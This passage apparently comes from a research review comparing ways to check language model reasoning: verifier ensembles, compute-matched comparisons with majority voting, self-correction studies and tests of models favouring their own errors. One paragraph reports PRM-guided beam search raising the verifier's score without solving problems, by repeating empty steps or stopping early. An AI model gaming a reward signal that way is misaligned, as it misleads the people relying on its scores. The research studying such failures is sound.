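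The next table shows averages over MATH, GPQA Diamond and two sets of MMLU questions, with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Pass@100 | 91.9% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.7% with one answer. The single verifier ranked highest on a public leaderboard was barely better than majority voting, and averaging ten such models was worse. These verifiers are large models trained to judge, so training alone does not make a verifier useful on a new set of questions.

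Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that Weaver shrinks the generation-verification gap by 14.5% on average. They define the gap as pass@N minus the accuracy achieved, so a smaller gap is better, unlike the gap that Song and colleagues measured. The 14.5% is probably in percentage points. In the table, the reduction is slightly larger, at 15.5 points, from 19.7 with majority voting to 4.2 with Weaver.

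Weaver also works with smaller models. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, it reached an average accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for majority voting. This is close to what majority voting achieves with the 70-billion-parameter generator.

### Copying the ensemble into a small model

Running more than 30 verifiers on every solution takes a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a 396-million-parameter model, less than a hundredth the size of the generator, to predict Weaver's estimated probability from the question and the solution. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA Diamond and beat majority voting by about 23 points, while adding 0.57% to the compute needed to generate the solutions.

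The small model was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, so the test solutions came from the same generator and the same question set as its training data. It scores each solution after one reading, without writing out any reasoning. A model of this size could hardly work through graduate-level physics and chemistry that way. It more likely learned which features of Llama's solutions go with a high score from Weaver. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their small verifiers relied on coarse heuristics of this kind. Such a verifier can work well for very little compute as long as the generator and the type of question stay the same. A developer who changes either would have to test it again, and may need to rerun the whole ensemble to train a new one.

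## Comparisons at equal computing cost

Most best-of-N experiments compare methods using the same number of sampled solutions. This comparison doesn't count the computation used to check the solutions, which was considerable for GenRM because it generated 32 critiques of each one.

### The price of a check

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. A 70-billion-parameter generator therefore performs about 140 trillion operations to write a 1,000-token solution. A 7-billion-parameter verifier performs a tenth as many to read that solution once, because it has a tenth of the parameters. If it also writes a 2,000-token critique, it handles 3,000 tokens and performs 30% as many operations as the generator did to write the solution. A self-check of that length by the generator takes three times as many operations as writing the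 solution.

The table shows what can be done with a computing budget of 16 units. The last column assumes that each solution has an independent 20% chance of being right.

| Check | Cost per check | Solutions within 16 units | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 0 | 16 | 97% |
| 7B verifier, one reading | 0.1 | 14 | 96% |
| 7B verifier, written critique | 0.3 | 12 | 93% |
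| 70B self-check, written critique | 3 | 4 | 59% |

With only four solutions to choose from, even a perfect self-check would solve this problem at most 59% of the time. The small generative verifier would match this if it picked a correct solution 63% of the time when there was one. At this compute budget, self-checking must be much more accurate than the small verifier to be worth the extra computation.

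Repeated critiques quickly use up the small verifier's advantage. If it rereads each solution for each of 32 critiques, checking one solution takes 9.6 units of compute, and the budget covers only that solution.

### Costs outside the count

Counting operations leaves out memory use. At two bytes per parameter, the 7B verifier adds 14 gigabytes to the generator's 140, while self-checking needs no second set of weights. The approximation also ignores part of the attention computation, which grows with the length of the text.

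Models can also reuse stored computation. If the verifier keeps the results of its first reading, 32 critiques take 6.5 units instead of 9.6. A generator that checks its solution in the same conversation doesn't have to read it again, so the self-check takes 2 units and the budget covers five solutions instead of four. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates the saving when two verifiers share computation. Its two versions of a 7B PRM share all but the last 4 of their 28 layers, so running them together would take about as much computation as one 8B model rather than two 7B ones. The experiments ran the two versions separately and didn't measure this saving.

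The number of operations also predicts waiting time poorly. A model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one after another. Sixteen solutions written in parallel take about as long as the slowest one, whereas adding a 2,000-token self-check to a 1,000-token solution triples the number of tokens the generator writes in sequence. A small verifier that only reads adds very little delay.

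The choice of which tokens to count can change a comparison. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), one verified answer to a GPQA question used as many written tokens as 8.5 plain answers. When the tokens that the models read were also counted, one verified answer equaled 19.2 plain answers. A majority vote with the same token budget as the verifier could therefore use either eight or nineteen samples.

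### When a majority vote is the better buy

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with generative verifiers at equal cost. The same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, wrote both the solutions and the critiques. They measured the cost of *S* solutions with *V* critiques each as

*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*),

where λ is the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution. The formula counts only written tokens. Their fine-tuned verifiers had λ = 2, so a solution with 32 critiques cost 65 units.

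Voting with Llama 3.1 8B stopped improving at about 128 solutions on MATH. Generating those 128 solutions takes slightly less computation than generating two solutions with 32 critiques each. Using fewer critiques per solution would allow more solutions, but Singhi and colleagues found that good results usually took at least 32.

| Model | Test | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Compute for a larger gain | Gain over voting |
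|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH | Prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The multiples are relative to the compute used for voting. In every case, voting was better at low budgets, and the verifier did better only after voting had stopped improving. Some of the final gains are too small to mean much. The MATH results come from 128 problems, so a 1.7% gain is about two problems, and a 2.5% gain on the 30 AIME problems is less than one problem.

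The verifier was most useful on hard problems, where the right answer is often too rare to win a vote. On the hardest level of MATH, it improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms.

Singhi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B as a verifier with only a prompt, and again after fine-tuning it on critiques written by GPT-4o with access to a correct solution. The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute to reach the same accuracy. Model size, model family and generator were unchanged, so the reduction came from training, including whatever the verifier learned from the stronger GPT-4o. By comparison, replacing a 70B judge with a 7B one reduces compute per token by a factor of ten.

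Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing computing budget, *C*, between solutions and critiques. For the fine-tuned Llama verifier, the best number of solutions rose in proportion to *C*^0.57 and the best number of critiques per solution in proportion to *C*^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best allocation would therefore be about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

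These results are evidence against checking that uses a lot of compute, whether by the generator or by a verifier of the same size. They are only weak evidence about a 7B verifier that reads each of a 70B generator's solutions once, because that verifier only has to make up for the loss of two votes in sixteen. Voting also works only if a program can tell when two answers agree, which rules out most proofs.

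### Search, revision and difficulty

A verifier can also guide the search for a solution, or the generator can use the same computing budget to revise its own attempts. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* tested both methods on MATH with PaLM 2 models, using a PRM to guide the search and a generator fine-tuned to make the revisions. The researchers sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the base model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

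Beam search clearly beat best-of-N when the budget was small. At larger budgets, it often did worse, partly because it became less accurate on easy problems as the budget grew. It raised the PRM's score without solving the problem, for example by repeating steps that added nothing or stopping after one or two steps. On problems of medium to high difficulty, beam search kept its lead over best-of-N, but no method made much progress at the hardest level.

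A more elaborate search, which wrote a few steps ahead before scoring each candidate, generally did worst when given the same amount of computation. Looking ahead should in principle make the scores more accurate, but it left less computation for generating samples. Using the verifier more selectively can reduce computation. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), a method that filtered intermediate steps before verifying them reached 51.8% on MATH with 54 verifier calls, compared with 45.0% with 64 calls for a version that verified everything.

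The researchers trained the revising model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They chose wrong answers that resembled the right one so that the model would learn to correct a mistake rather than start again. The model's accuracy rose with each revision, even beyond the four it had trained on. But it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, because the earlier answers in its training examples were all wrong. The system therefore used a verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the attempts in the chain, instead of always using the last one.

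Accuracy on easy problems was highest when the whole budget went on successive revisions. Harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts, probably because revisions tend to repair the current approach rather than try a different one. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched or beat best-of-N with as few as a quarter of the samples, for instance 64 instead of 256. Choosing the search method by difficulty gave a similar saving at small budgets.

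The fourfold saving leaves out the computation used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, eight times the larger budget in that example. A version that estimated difficulty from the verifier's scores instead of the known answers worked nearly as well in many cases, but used just as many samples. The comparison also counts each revision as one sample, although the model has to process up to four earlier attempts first. The fourfold figure is best read as the most that could be saved if difficulty could be estimated accurately with little computation.

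The study doesn't show whether a trained verifier beats untrained self-checking, because the revising model was also trained. The researchers fine-tuned it because prompting existing models to correct their own reasoning had been largely ineffective.

They also compared a small model using extra sampling with a model about 14 times larger, counting the operations spent on both pretraining and answering. The small model often did better on easy and intermediate problems, while the larger model did better on the hardest. The result also depended on how many questions a model answers over its lifetime. With few questions, the larger model's pretraining adds a lot of computation per answer, but with very many, the small model's extra samples eventually take more computation overall.

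### Small models that check with code

A small generator may judge its own work poorly because it can't do the arithmetic. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) tested how well a 1B Llama model could check sums of three-digit numbers. The model's accuracy fell as the sums lengthened from three numbers to ten, but stayed much steadier when it could write and run a short program.

T1 divides checking into two stages. The model first writes code to test the calculations, and the system discards any solution that fails. A fine-tuned verifier then scores the remaining solutions on everything else, such as whether the reasoning follows. The generator and both checkers share one base model. Each checker adds a small set of weights trained on the outputs of larger models. T1 therefore falls between self-checking and a separate trained verifier, since it needs almost no extra memory but is still trained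 for the task.

Kang and colleagues justify the division with a theorem about memorisation. For numbers below 1,000, there are about two billion possible statements of the form *a* + *b* = *c*. They argue that the information a model must store grows with the cube of the range if it has no calculator, while a model with a calculator needs to store none. The argument is convincing only if a model must learn each sum as a separate fact. A model that has learned to add column by column doesn't need to store each sum, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

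On MATH, with 64 solutions per problem, the code check added 5.2 points to the accuracy of a 1B generative verifier, 4.2 points to a 3B one and 4.0 to an 8B one. The 1B verifier with code beat the 8B verifier without it. If the code and the critique are about equally long, the 1B verifier with code also needs only about a quarter as many operations as the 8B verifier alone. The code check helped with algebra and number theory but lowered accuracy in geometry and did not help on the hardest problems.

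The same approach can check facts against documents. On the health questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the 1B model scored 31.1% with either a majority vote or its trained verifier. Checking against retrieved Wikipedia articles raised the score to 34.1%, and checking against documents written by GPT-4o raised it to 43.0%. Much of the second gain presumably came from GPT-4o's knowledge.

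Kang and colleagues compare the methods at equal numbers of solutions, which makes some of the results appear to take less computation than they do. A 0.5B Qwen model that wrote 16 solutions and used code checks matched a single answer from a 1.5B model. If all solutions are about the same length, writing 16 with the smaller model takes more than five times as many operations as writing one with the larger model, not counting the checks.

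### An untrained large model as the scorer

Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, reverse the usual arrangement of a large generator and a small verifier. A small model writes several possible continuations of a fixed length, usually 20 tokens. A large model that was not trained as a verifier scores them but writes no text itself. The system keeps the best continuation, and the small model continues from there.

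The score is the average log-probability per token that the large model gives the continuation, minus the small model's average. Suppose the large model gives continuation A an average of −0.3 and B −0.5, while the small model gives A −0.2 and B −0.9. The large model's average is higher for A, but the difference between the models is −0.1 for A and +0.4 for B, so the system keeps B. Subtracting the small model's average favours continuations that the small model scores low relative to the large one. The equal lengths matter because the large model gave longer reasoning steps higher scores, even after averaging over tokens.

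This guidance changes what the small model writes, so it can solve more problems than even a perfect choice among finished, unguided solutions would (pass@N). With eight candidates at a time, a 1B Llama model guided by a 70B one solved 71.3% of GSM8K problems. When the 1B model wrote eight solutions without guidance, at least one was right for 70.5% of the problems.

Chegini and Feizi compared the method with search guided by a trained 72B PRM from the Qwen team, using roughly equal numbers of scoring rounds. Across five mathematics tests, the untrained scorer averaged about 2 points higher with a 1.5B Qwen generator and about 5 points higher with the 1B Llama generator. In the Llama experiment, however, only the untrained scorer came from the same family as the generator, so its advantage may have come from familiarity with the generator's style.

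The comparison using a 7B Qwen generator is a better test of the effect of training, because both scorers were Qwen models with 72 billion parameters. The guided methods considered 16 candidates at a time.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, single answer | 82.6% | 70.0% | 52.9% |
| 7B, majority vote of 16 | 91.9% | 77.2% | 60.1% |
| 7B, guided by untrained 72B model | 91.7% | 81.8% | 63.7% |
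| 7B, guided by trained 72B PRM | 95.5% | 84.0% | 65.2% |
| 72B, single answer | 90.5% | 80.6% | 64.1% |

Here the trained PRM scored 1.5 points higher on average. That is a modest gain given the step labels and training it required, and some of it may come from the PRM's base model, which was specialised in mathematics.

Matching the number of scoring rounds also leaves large differences in computation. On GSM8K with the 1.5B generator and eight candidates, solutions averaged 173 tokens with the untrained 32B scorer and 311 with the 72B PRM. Because a scorer reads every candidate, the PRM's larger size and longer solutions meant it performed about four times as many operations. With 32 candidates, the untrained scorer would use about as much computation as the PRM with eight, and its accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 86.0% for the PRM.

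The 32B model scored 94.8% with a single answer of only 164 tokens. It had to read almost 1,400 tokens to guide the small model to 85.7% with eight candidates. Letting the large model answer therefore takes fewer operations and gives a higher score. Guidance could still be faster, because the large model reads candidates in parallel instead of writing one token at a time, but Chegini and Feizi give no timings.

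### Fairer baselines for newer models

A reasoning model can also use the available computation to think longer before giving its first answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) tested a method that decides after each answer whether to accept it or use more computation on it. The most important baseline in these experiments was a longer first attempt. The paper argues that comparisons should count all tokens, waiting time and verifier calls, and report how often a method changes a right answer to a wrong one.

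Changing how models check their own work can also make self-checking more effective for the same amount of compute. *V₁* (2026) had models compare their own solutions in pairs, much as Zhao and colleagues did for the closest candidates. This worked better than judging solutions one at a time, even when both methods made the same number of model calls. But a call that compares two solutions takes about twice as much input as one that judges a single solution, so the pairwise method may still have used more compute.

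*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* compared a verifier with voting on GPQA. When both methods accepted answers to the same share of questions, the data did not show that either was better, or that they were equally good. The verifier could decline to answer, and accepted answers to roughly a third of the questions. Voting could also decline when the samples disagreed, but with eight samples it couldn't be as selective as the verifier, accepting 57% of the questions even when every sample that gave an answer had to agree. With 30 samples, voting could accept 41% at a precision of 92.7%, but this took 1.57 times as many tokens as the verifier.

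The separate effects of size and training are clearest in the older experiments. Singhi and colleagues varied the training of a verifier of fixed size, and Kang and colleagues varied the size of trained verifiers. Neither study compared a small trained verifier with a larger prompted judge using the same number of operations, which is the choice facing a developer with 16 units.

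## Experiments that vary who checks whose work

A small trained verifier usually differs from a self-checking generator in both skill and independence. To separate the two, researchers can keep the task and prompt fixed and have several models judge one another's solutions as well as their own. They can then measure how lenient each model is as a judge, how convincing its mistakes are, and whether it judges its own work differently.

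Comparing raw acceptance rates isn't enough. Suppose models A and B judge wrong answers that both of them have written:

| Verifier | Accepts A's wrong answers | Accepts B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% |

B may favour its own mistakes even though it accepts them no more often than A's. This can be tested by converting the acceptance rates to odds, the ratio of acceptances to rejections, so that 80% becomes 4 and 50% becomes 1. The test assumes that the odds are the product of three factors: the verifier's leniency, how convincing the author's mistakes are, and an extra factor for judging one's own work, equal for both models. The numbers then fit only if A is twice as lenient as B, A's mistakes are twice as convincing as B's, and the extra factor is 2. Under this assumption, B does favour its own mistakes, but it accepts them at the same rate as A's because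 they are half as convincing.

### Self-correction without outside help

Most early experiments had models judge only their own answers, usually to decide whether to revise them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 70B. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure, but their systems used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues tested the procedure both with and without using the correct answer in this way.

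| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised without that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

If the system stops at the first right answer, revision can never replace a right answer with a wrong one, so accuracy cannot fall. Even random guessing would look like self-correction. On CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each, two different random guesses among the four options left after a wrong answer would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4's from 82% to 91%. When the models revised their own answers, GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than that, and GPT-4 did worse.

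Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Revision is riskier for a more accurate model because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. At 95.5% accuracy, there are about 21 right answers for each wrong one, so revision breaks even only if the share of wrong answers it repairs is about 21 times the share of right answers it spoils.

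Some of the reported declines are too small to be meaningful. With three different review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91%, a difference of one to three questions out of 200. Llama 2's accuracy fell much further, from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

Debate among copies of one model was less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds wrote nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%, and a vote over three reached 82.5%. A likely reason is that copies that read one another's answers tend to converge, so their nine responses contain fewer independent attempts.

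An incomplete first prompt can also make self-correction look useful. In a constrained writing task from an earlier paper, the review prompt gave fuller instructions than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### An earlier claim that self-checking works

A year earlier, *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) had reported gains from a different kind of check. The model samples several answers to an arithmetic problem. It then takes each answer as given, hides one of the numbers in the problem, and tries to recover that number by working backwards. The system repeats this several times for each number and keeps the answer that most often leads the model to the hidden numbers.

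In Tim's cable problem, the check hides the $60 price of the cable package and works it out from the answer. The correct answer, $34 saved, plus $26 for streaming gives $60, which matches the problem. With the wrong answer, $42, a model that reads the problem correctly gets $68 and finds the mismatch. But a model that misses the word "each" again will put streaming at $18, and since $42 + $18 = $60, the check confirms the wrong answer. The right answer would fail the same check, because $34 + $18 is $52. Working backwards changes the calculation, but it doesn't stop the model from misreading the problem the same way twice.

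With code-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 series, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.81% to 65.14%. However, the 60.81% baseline used a single answer per problem, while the method chose among several. Majority voting alone reached 78.00%, and adding backward checks raised this to 78.32%, about four more problems out of 1,319. Across eight tests, the checks never added more than 0.4 points to this model's voting accuracy.

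The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Weng and colleagues used self-checking to choose among answers, and Huang and colleagues used it to trigger revisions, but in both cases it added little to what a vote could achieve. Gemini 1.5 Pro later succeeded in choosing among 200 of its own solutions, but it was a more capable model and used far more computation.

In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey this work along with Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati's study of reasoning and planning tasks. They conclude that even large models may fail to revise wrong reasoning without reliable outside feedback, but caution that the findings concern particular models, prompts and tasks. For many puzzles and planning problems, a program can provide this feedback by testing a proposed solution against the rules. Such a program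 is fully independent of the generator and makes no mistakes, so experiments that use one show what revision could achieve with a perfect verifier, but not how well another language model would do in its place.

### Small generators with weak and strong verifiers

In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) separated finding mistakes from repairing them, as Tyen and colleagues had done, but used Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B. They first trained each model to revise, using critiques it had written while looking at a correct solution. They kept only critiques that followed a set format and led the same model to the right answer. For Gemma on GSM8K, 4,623 of 52,669 critiques passed.

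They then kept the trained reviser fixed and changed the verifier that decided which solutions to revise. The weak verifier was the same small model, fine-tuned on outcome labels. The strong verifier was prompted GPT-4, and the answer key served as a perfect verifier. The table shows the results for Llama 2 on GSM8K.

| Verifier | Solutions sent for revision | Revisions ending in a right answer |
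|---|---|---|
| Same model, trained to verify | 19.0% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 63.3% | 15.6% |
| Answer key | 62.8% | 14.0% |

The trained self-verifier flagged only 19.0% of the solutions, although 62.8% were wrong, so it must have accepted about 70% or more of the wrong ones. It was this lenient partly because the researchers set its threshold to maximise final accuracy on a separate set of problems. Since the reviser succeeds about one time in seven, it makes sense to leave doubtful solutions alone.

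Revision raised Gemma's accuracy by an average of 8.3 points over five tests when GPT-4 was the verifier, but the gains were minor at best with the self-verifier. More training data for the reviser helped only when the verifier was strong.

Unusually, the weak verifier in this study was trained and the strong one was not. Training on outcome labels did not make up for GPT-4's greater ability. The study can't show how much the verifier's independence from the generator mattered, because GPT-4 was both more capable than the generator and unrelated to it. The result is compatible with the success of the small verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues trained, because those ranked 100 solutions rather than accepting or rejecting one. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their weak verifiers became more useful when the system combined verdicts on several solutions.

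### Checking within and across model families

In the largest study of pairings, which introduced verifier gain, Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Two cover mathematics (GSM8K and AIME), four cover general or specialist knowledge, and three consist of artificial problems (Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula).

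The main comparison uses the 21 models that had been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. They come from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Each verifier received a problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. Lu and colleagues averaged the results separately for the verifier's own solutions, solutions from other models in its family, and solutions from models in other families.

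Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions, slightly larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate verifiers, but they gained no more from self-checking than weaker models did. The stronger models also accepted more of the wrong solutions written by themselves or by other models in their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from self-checking, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained a little.

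Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models have less to gain because they already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If the generator has already found the mistakes it can, a second check by the same model should mostly miss the rest.

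This explanation is plausible, but a keyword count is weak evidence for it. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and long outputs have more room for such phrases. The four families also differ in accuracy and training, so the link between keywords and gain may have another cause. A better test would be to stop a model from checking while it solves a problem and see whether a separate check then helps more.

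The comparison between Qwen models before and after post-training is more informative. Post-training improved problem solving by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The models also became better at filtering solutions from other model families, which is good evidence that their checking improved. They became worse at filtering their own solutions, but this is harder to interpret because post-training changed the generator as well as the verifier.

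### Independence or easier work?

The same difficulty affects the comparison between self-checking and checking across model families. A strong model that checks itself judges a strong generator, while one that checks other families judges many generators, some much weaker. Verifier gain tends to be smaller when the generator is accurate, because there are fewer errors to remove. A strong model would therefore seem to gain more from checking others even if it had no bias towards its own work.

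To assess independence more directly, Lu and colleagues also measured how similar different models' solutions are. For twelve of the smaller models, they turned each solution into a vector representing its content and compared the vectors across models. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of each other's wrong answers they accepted. Across families, greater similarity also went with a lower gain. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

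They found the same pattern across model families with another measure, the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text. But neither measure captures whether two models make the same mistakes, which in theory limits how much a second check can help. Two solutions can be worded alike and fail in different places, or be worded quite differently and both overlook the same word in the problem, such as "each". Similarity may also rise with ability, since strong models tend to reach the same right answers.

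Family names show only roughly how independent two models are. Lu and colleagues count the DeepSeek models in their study as a separate family from Qwen2.5, although they are Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They also treat a model before post-training as a different family from the same model afterwards.

Gains from verification were clearly larger on mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT than on questions of knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Gains were also small on matrix multiplication, because the obvious way to check a product is to calculate it again. An independent verifier can help with a fact the generator doesn't know, but only if the verifier knows it.

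### When weak and strong verifiers perform alike

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how the generator's ability affects checking. The researchers tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and verifier, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models as a group solved it.

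Errors from strong generators were much harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, so some of this drop may reflect shared weaknesses, but nearly every verifier showed the same trend. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while strong ones tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

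Problem difficulty mainly affected how often verifiers accepted correct solutions. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which works badly when the problem is too hard for them. On hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected a correct one.

Zhou and colleagues then compared a weak verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with a strong one, GPT-4o. Each verifier filtered 64 solutions per problem, and the researchers measured the accuracy of those it kept. The two performed about equally well in three situations:

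| Situation | Why the verifiers perform alike |
|---|---|
| Easy problems | Both accept nearly all correct solutions |
| Very hard problems | Extra ability hardly improves the verdicts |
| Strong generators | Both miss most of the errors |

In these situations, the 7-billion-parameter verifier matched GPT-4o mainly because GPT-4o didn't help much either, so the match is weak evidence that a verifier of that size is good enough for a strong generator. Neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about ten points over a random pick from the 64 solutions, and the gain was often smaller. A random pick is a weak baseline, which a majority vote also usually beats.

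On problems of medium difficulty, a verifier's accuracy rose steadily with its ability to solve such problems. Strong verifiers helped fairly weak generators most. On 181 moderately easy problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

These results give more reason to doubt the comparison across families. If strong generators make errors that are harder to catch, a strong model will accept many of its own errors even if it judges all authors by the same standard. To show that a model is biased towards accepting its own errors, an experiment must separate that bias from how hard the errors are to catch, as in the example with models A and B.

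### A test for favouring one's own errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this separation using six open models that read both images and text. The models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them. A statistical model estimated each verifier's general leniency and how acceptable each generator's errors were, to isolate the effect of a model judging its own errors.

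All six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times higher depending on the model. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts half of comparable errors by other models would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

When the models verified their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. To test whether seeing the proposed answer swayed the models, Jin and colleagues hid it and had them solve the question again from the image. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the second attempt made the same or a compatible mistake. Using the second attempt as the check let through 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% for the ordinary check.

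A model's check of its own work is therefore not independent, even in a new conversation with the answer hidden. Its errors come largely from how it reads the image, and it reads the image the same way each time. The backward check of Weng and colleagues would face the same problem if the model misread the text.

Jin and colleagues got better results by narrowing the question in their method, MirageCheck. The model first gives a fresh answer without seeing the original one, then turns the difference between the two into a neutral question. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which side the shadow is on. The model answers this question from the image without seeing either earlier answer, and a last step decides which earlier answer the observation supports.

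This reduced the average false acceptance rate from 58.9% with the best competing method to 39.5%. But much of the reduction came from greater strictness. The published averages imply that the share of correct answers accepted also fell, from about 74% to 62%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a verifier accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, rose from 57.8% to 61.2% (chance is 50%).

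False acceptances also blocked revision. In a five-round loop with the ordinary check as feedback, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, much as in the earlier text-only experiments. With MirageCheck as feedback, accuracy ended at 41.3%, so better checks prevented the decline but didn't produce a useful gain.

Medical images are an unusually hard case. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 points higher on them than on general images. The models were also small, and most of the questions depend on what an image shows rather than on a long chain of steps. On competition proofs, Pandit and colleagues found no special weakness when GPT-5 judged its own work. The odds ratios are strong evidence that models can favour their own errors, but they don't measure how large this effect is in mathematics.

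### Leniency and shared blind spots

A model that accepts more of its own errors may miss specific kinds of error both when solving and when checking, or it may be lenient towards anything that looks like its own work. *Verification Mirage* measures its odds ratios on wrong answers, and telling these two explanations apart would also require a similar comparison on right answers.

Verifiers can differ in strictness without differing in skill. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had models judge scientific claims against text, tables and charts. Stricter instructions made Gemini 3.0 Flash accept fewer claims, both true and false, and looser instructions made it accept more. Its acceptance rates for true and false claims formed a single curve when plotted against each other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lay on the same curve. Claude had looked better at rejecting subtly false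 claims, but stricter instructions moved Gemini towards the same balance of errors. This suggests that the two models differed mainly in how strict they were.

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of other models' correct solutions and 40% of their wrong ones. When it judges its own solutions, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of 2.25 for both kinds, so the rates become 90% and 60%. If half of the solutions are correct in each case, verifier gain falls from 16.7 points to 10 points. Leniency toward correct and wrong solutions alike is therefore harmful when a generator keeps trying until its verifier accepts a solution.

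The same leniency does no harm in best-of-N, because it leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. This may partly explain why self-checking can work for choosing among many samples and still fail as a signal for revision. A shared blind spot does more damage there, because it raises the scores of particular wrong solutions above those of correct ones.

### Trained verifiers in the same design

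Nearly all the verifiers in these experiments were general-purpose models given a prompt. The results therefore support using an independent checker, but they provide little evidence of how much training the checker would add. The exception, the small self-verifier of Zhang and colleagues, was trained but was neither independent nor very capable. In the word-sorting experiment with GenRM, by contrast, training helped a great deal even though the generator and verifier were built from the same small model.

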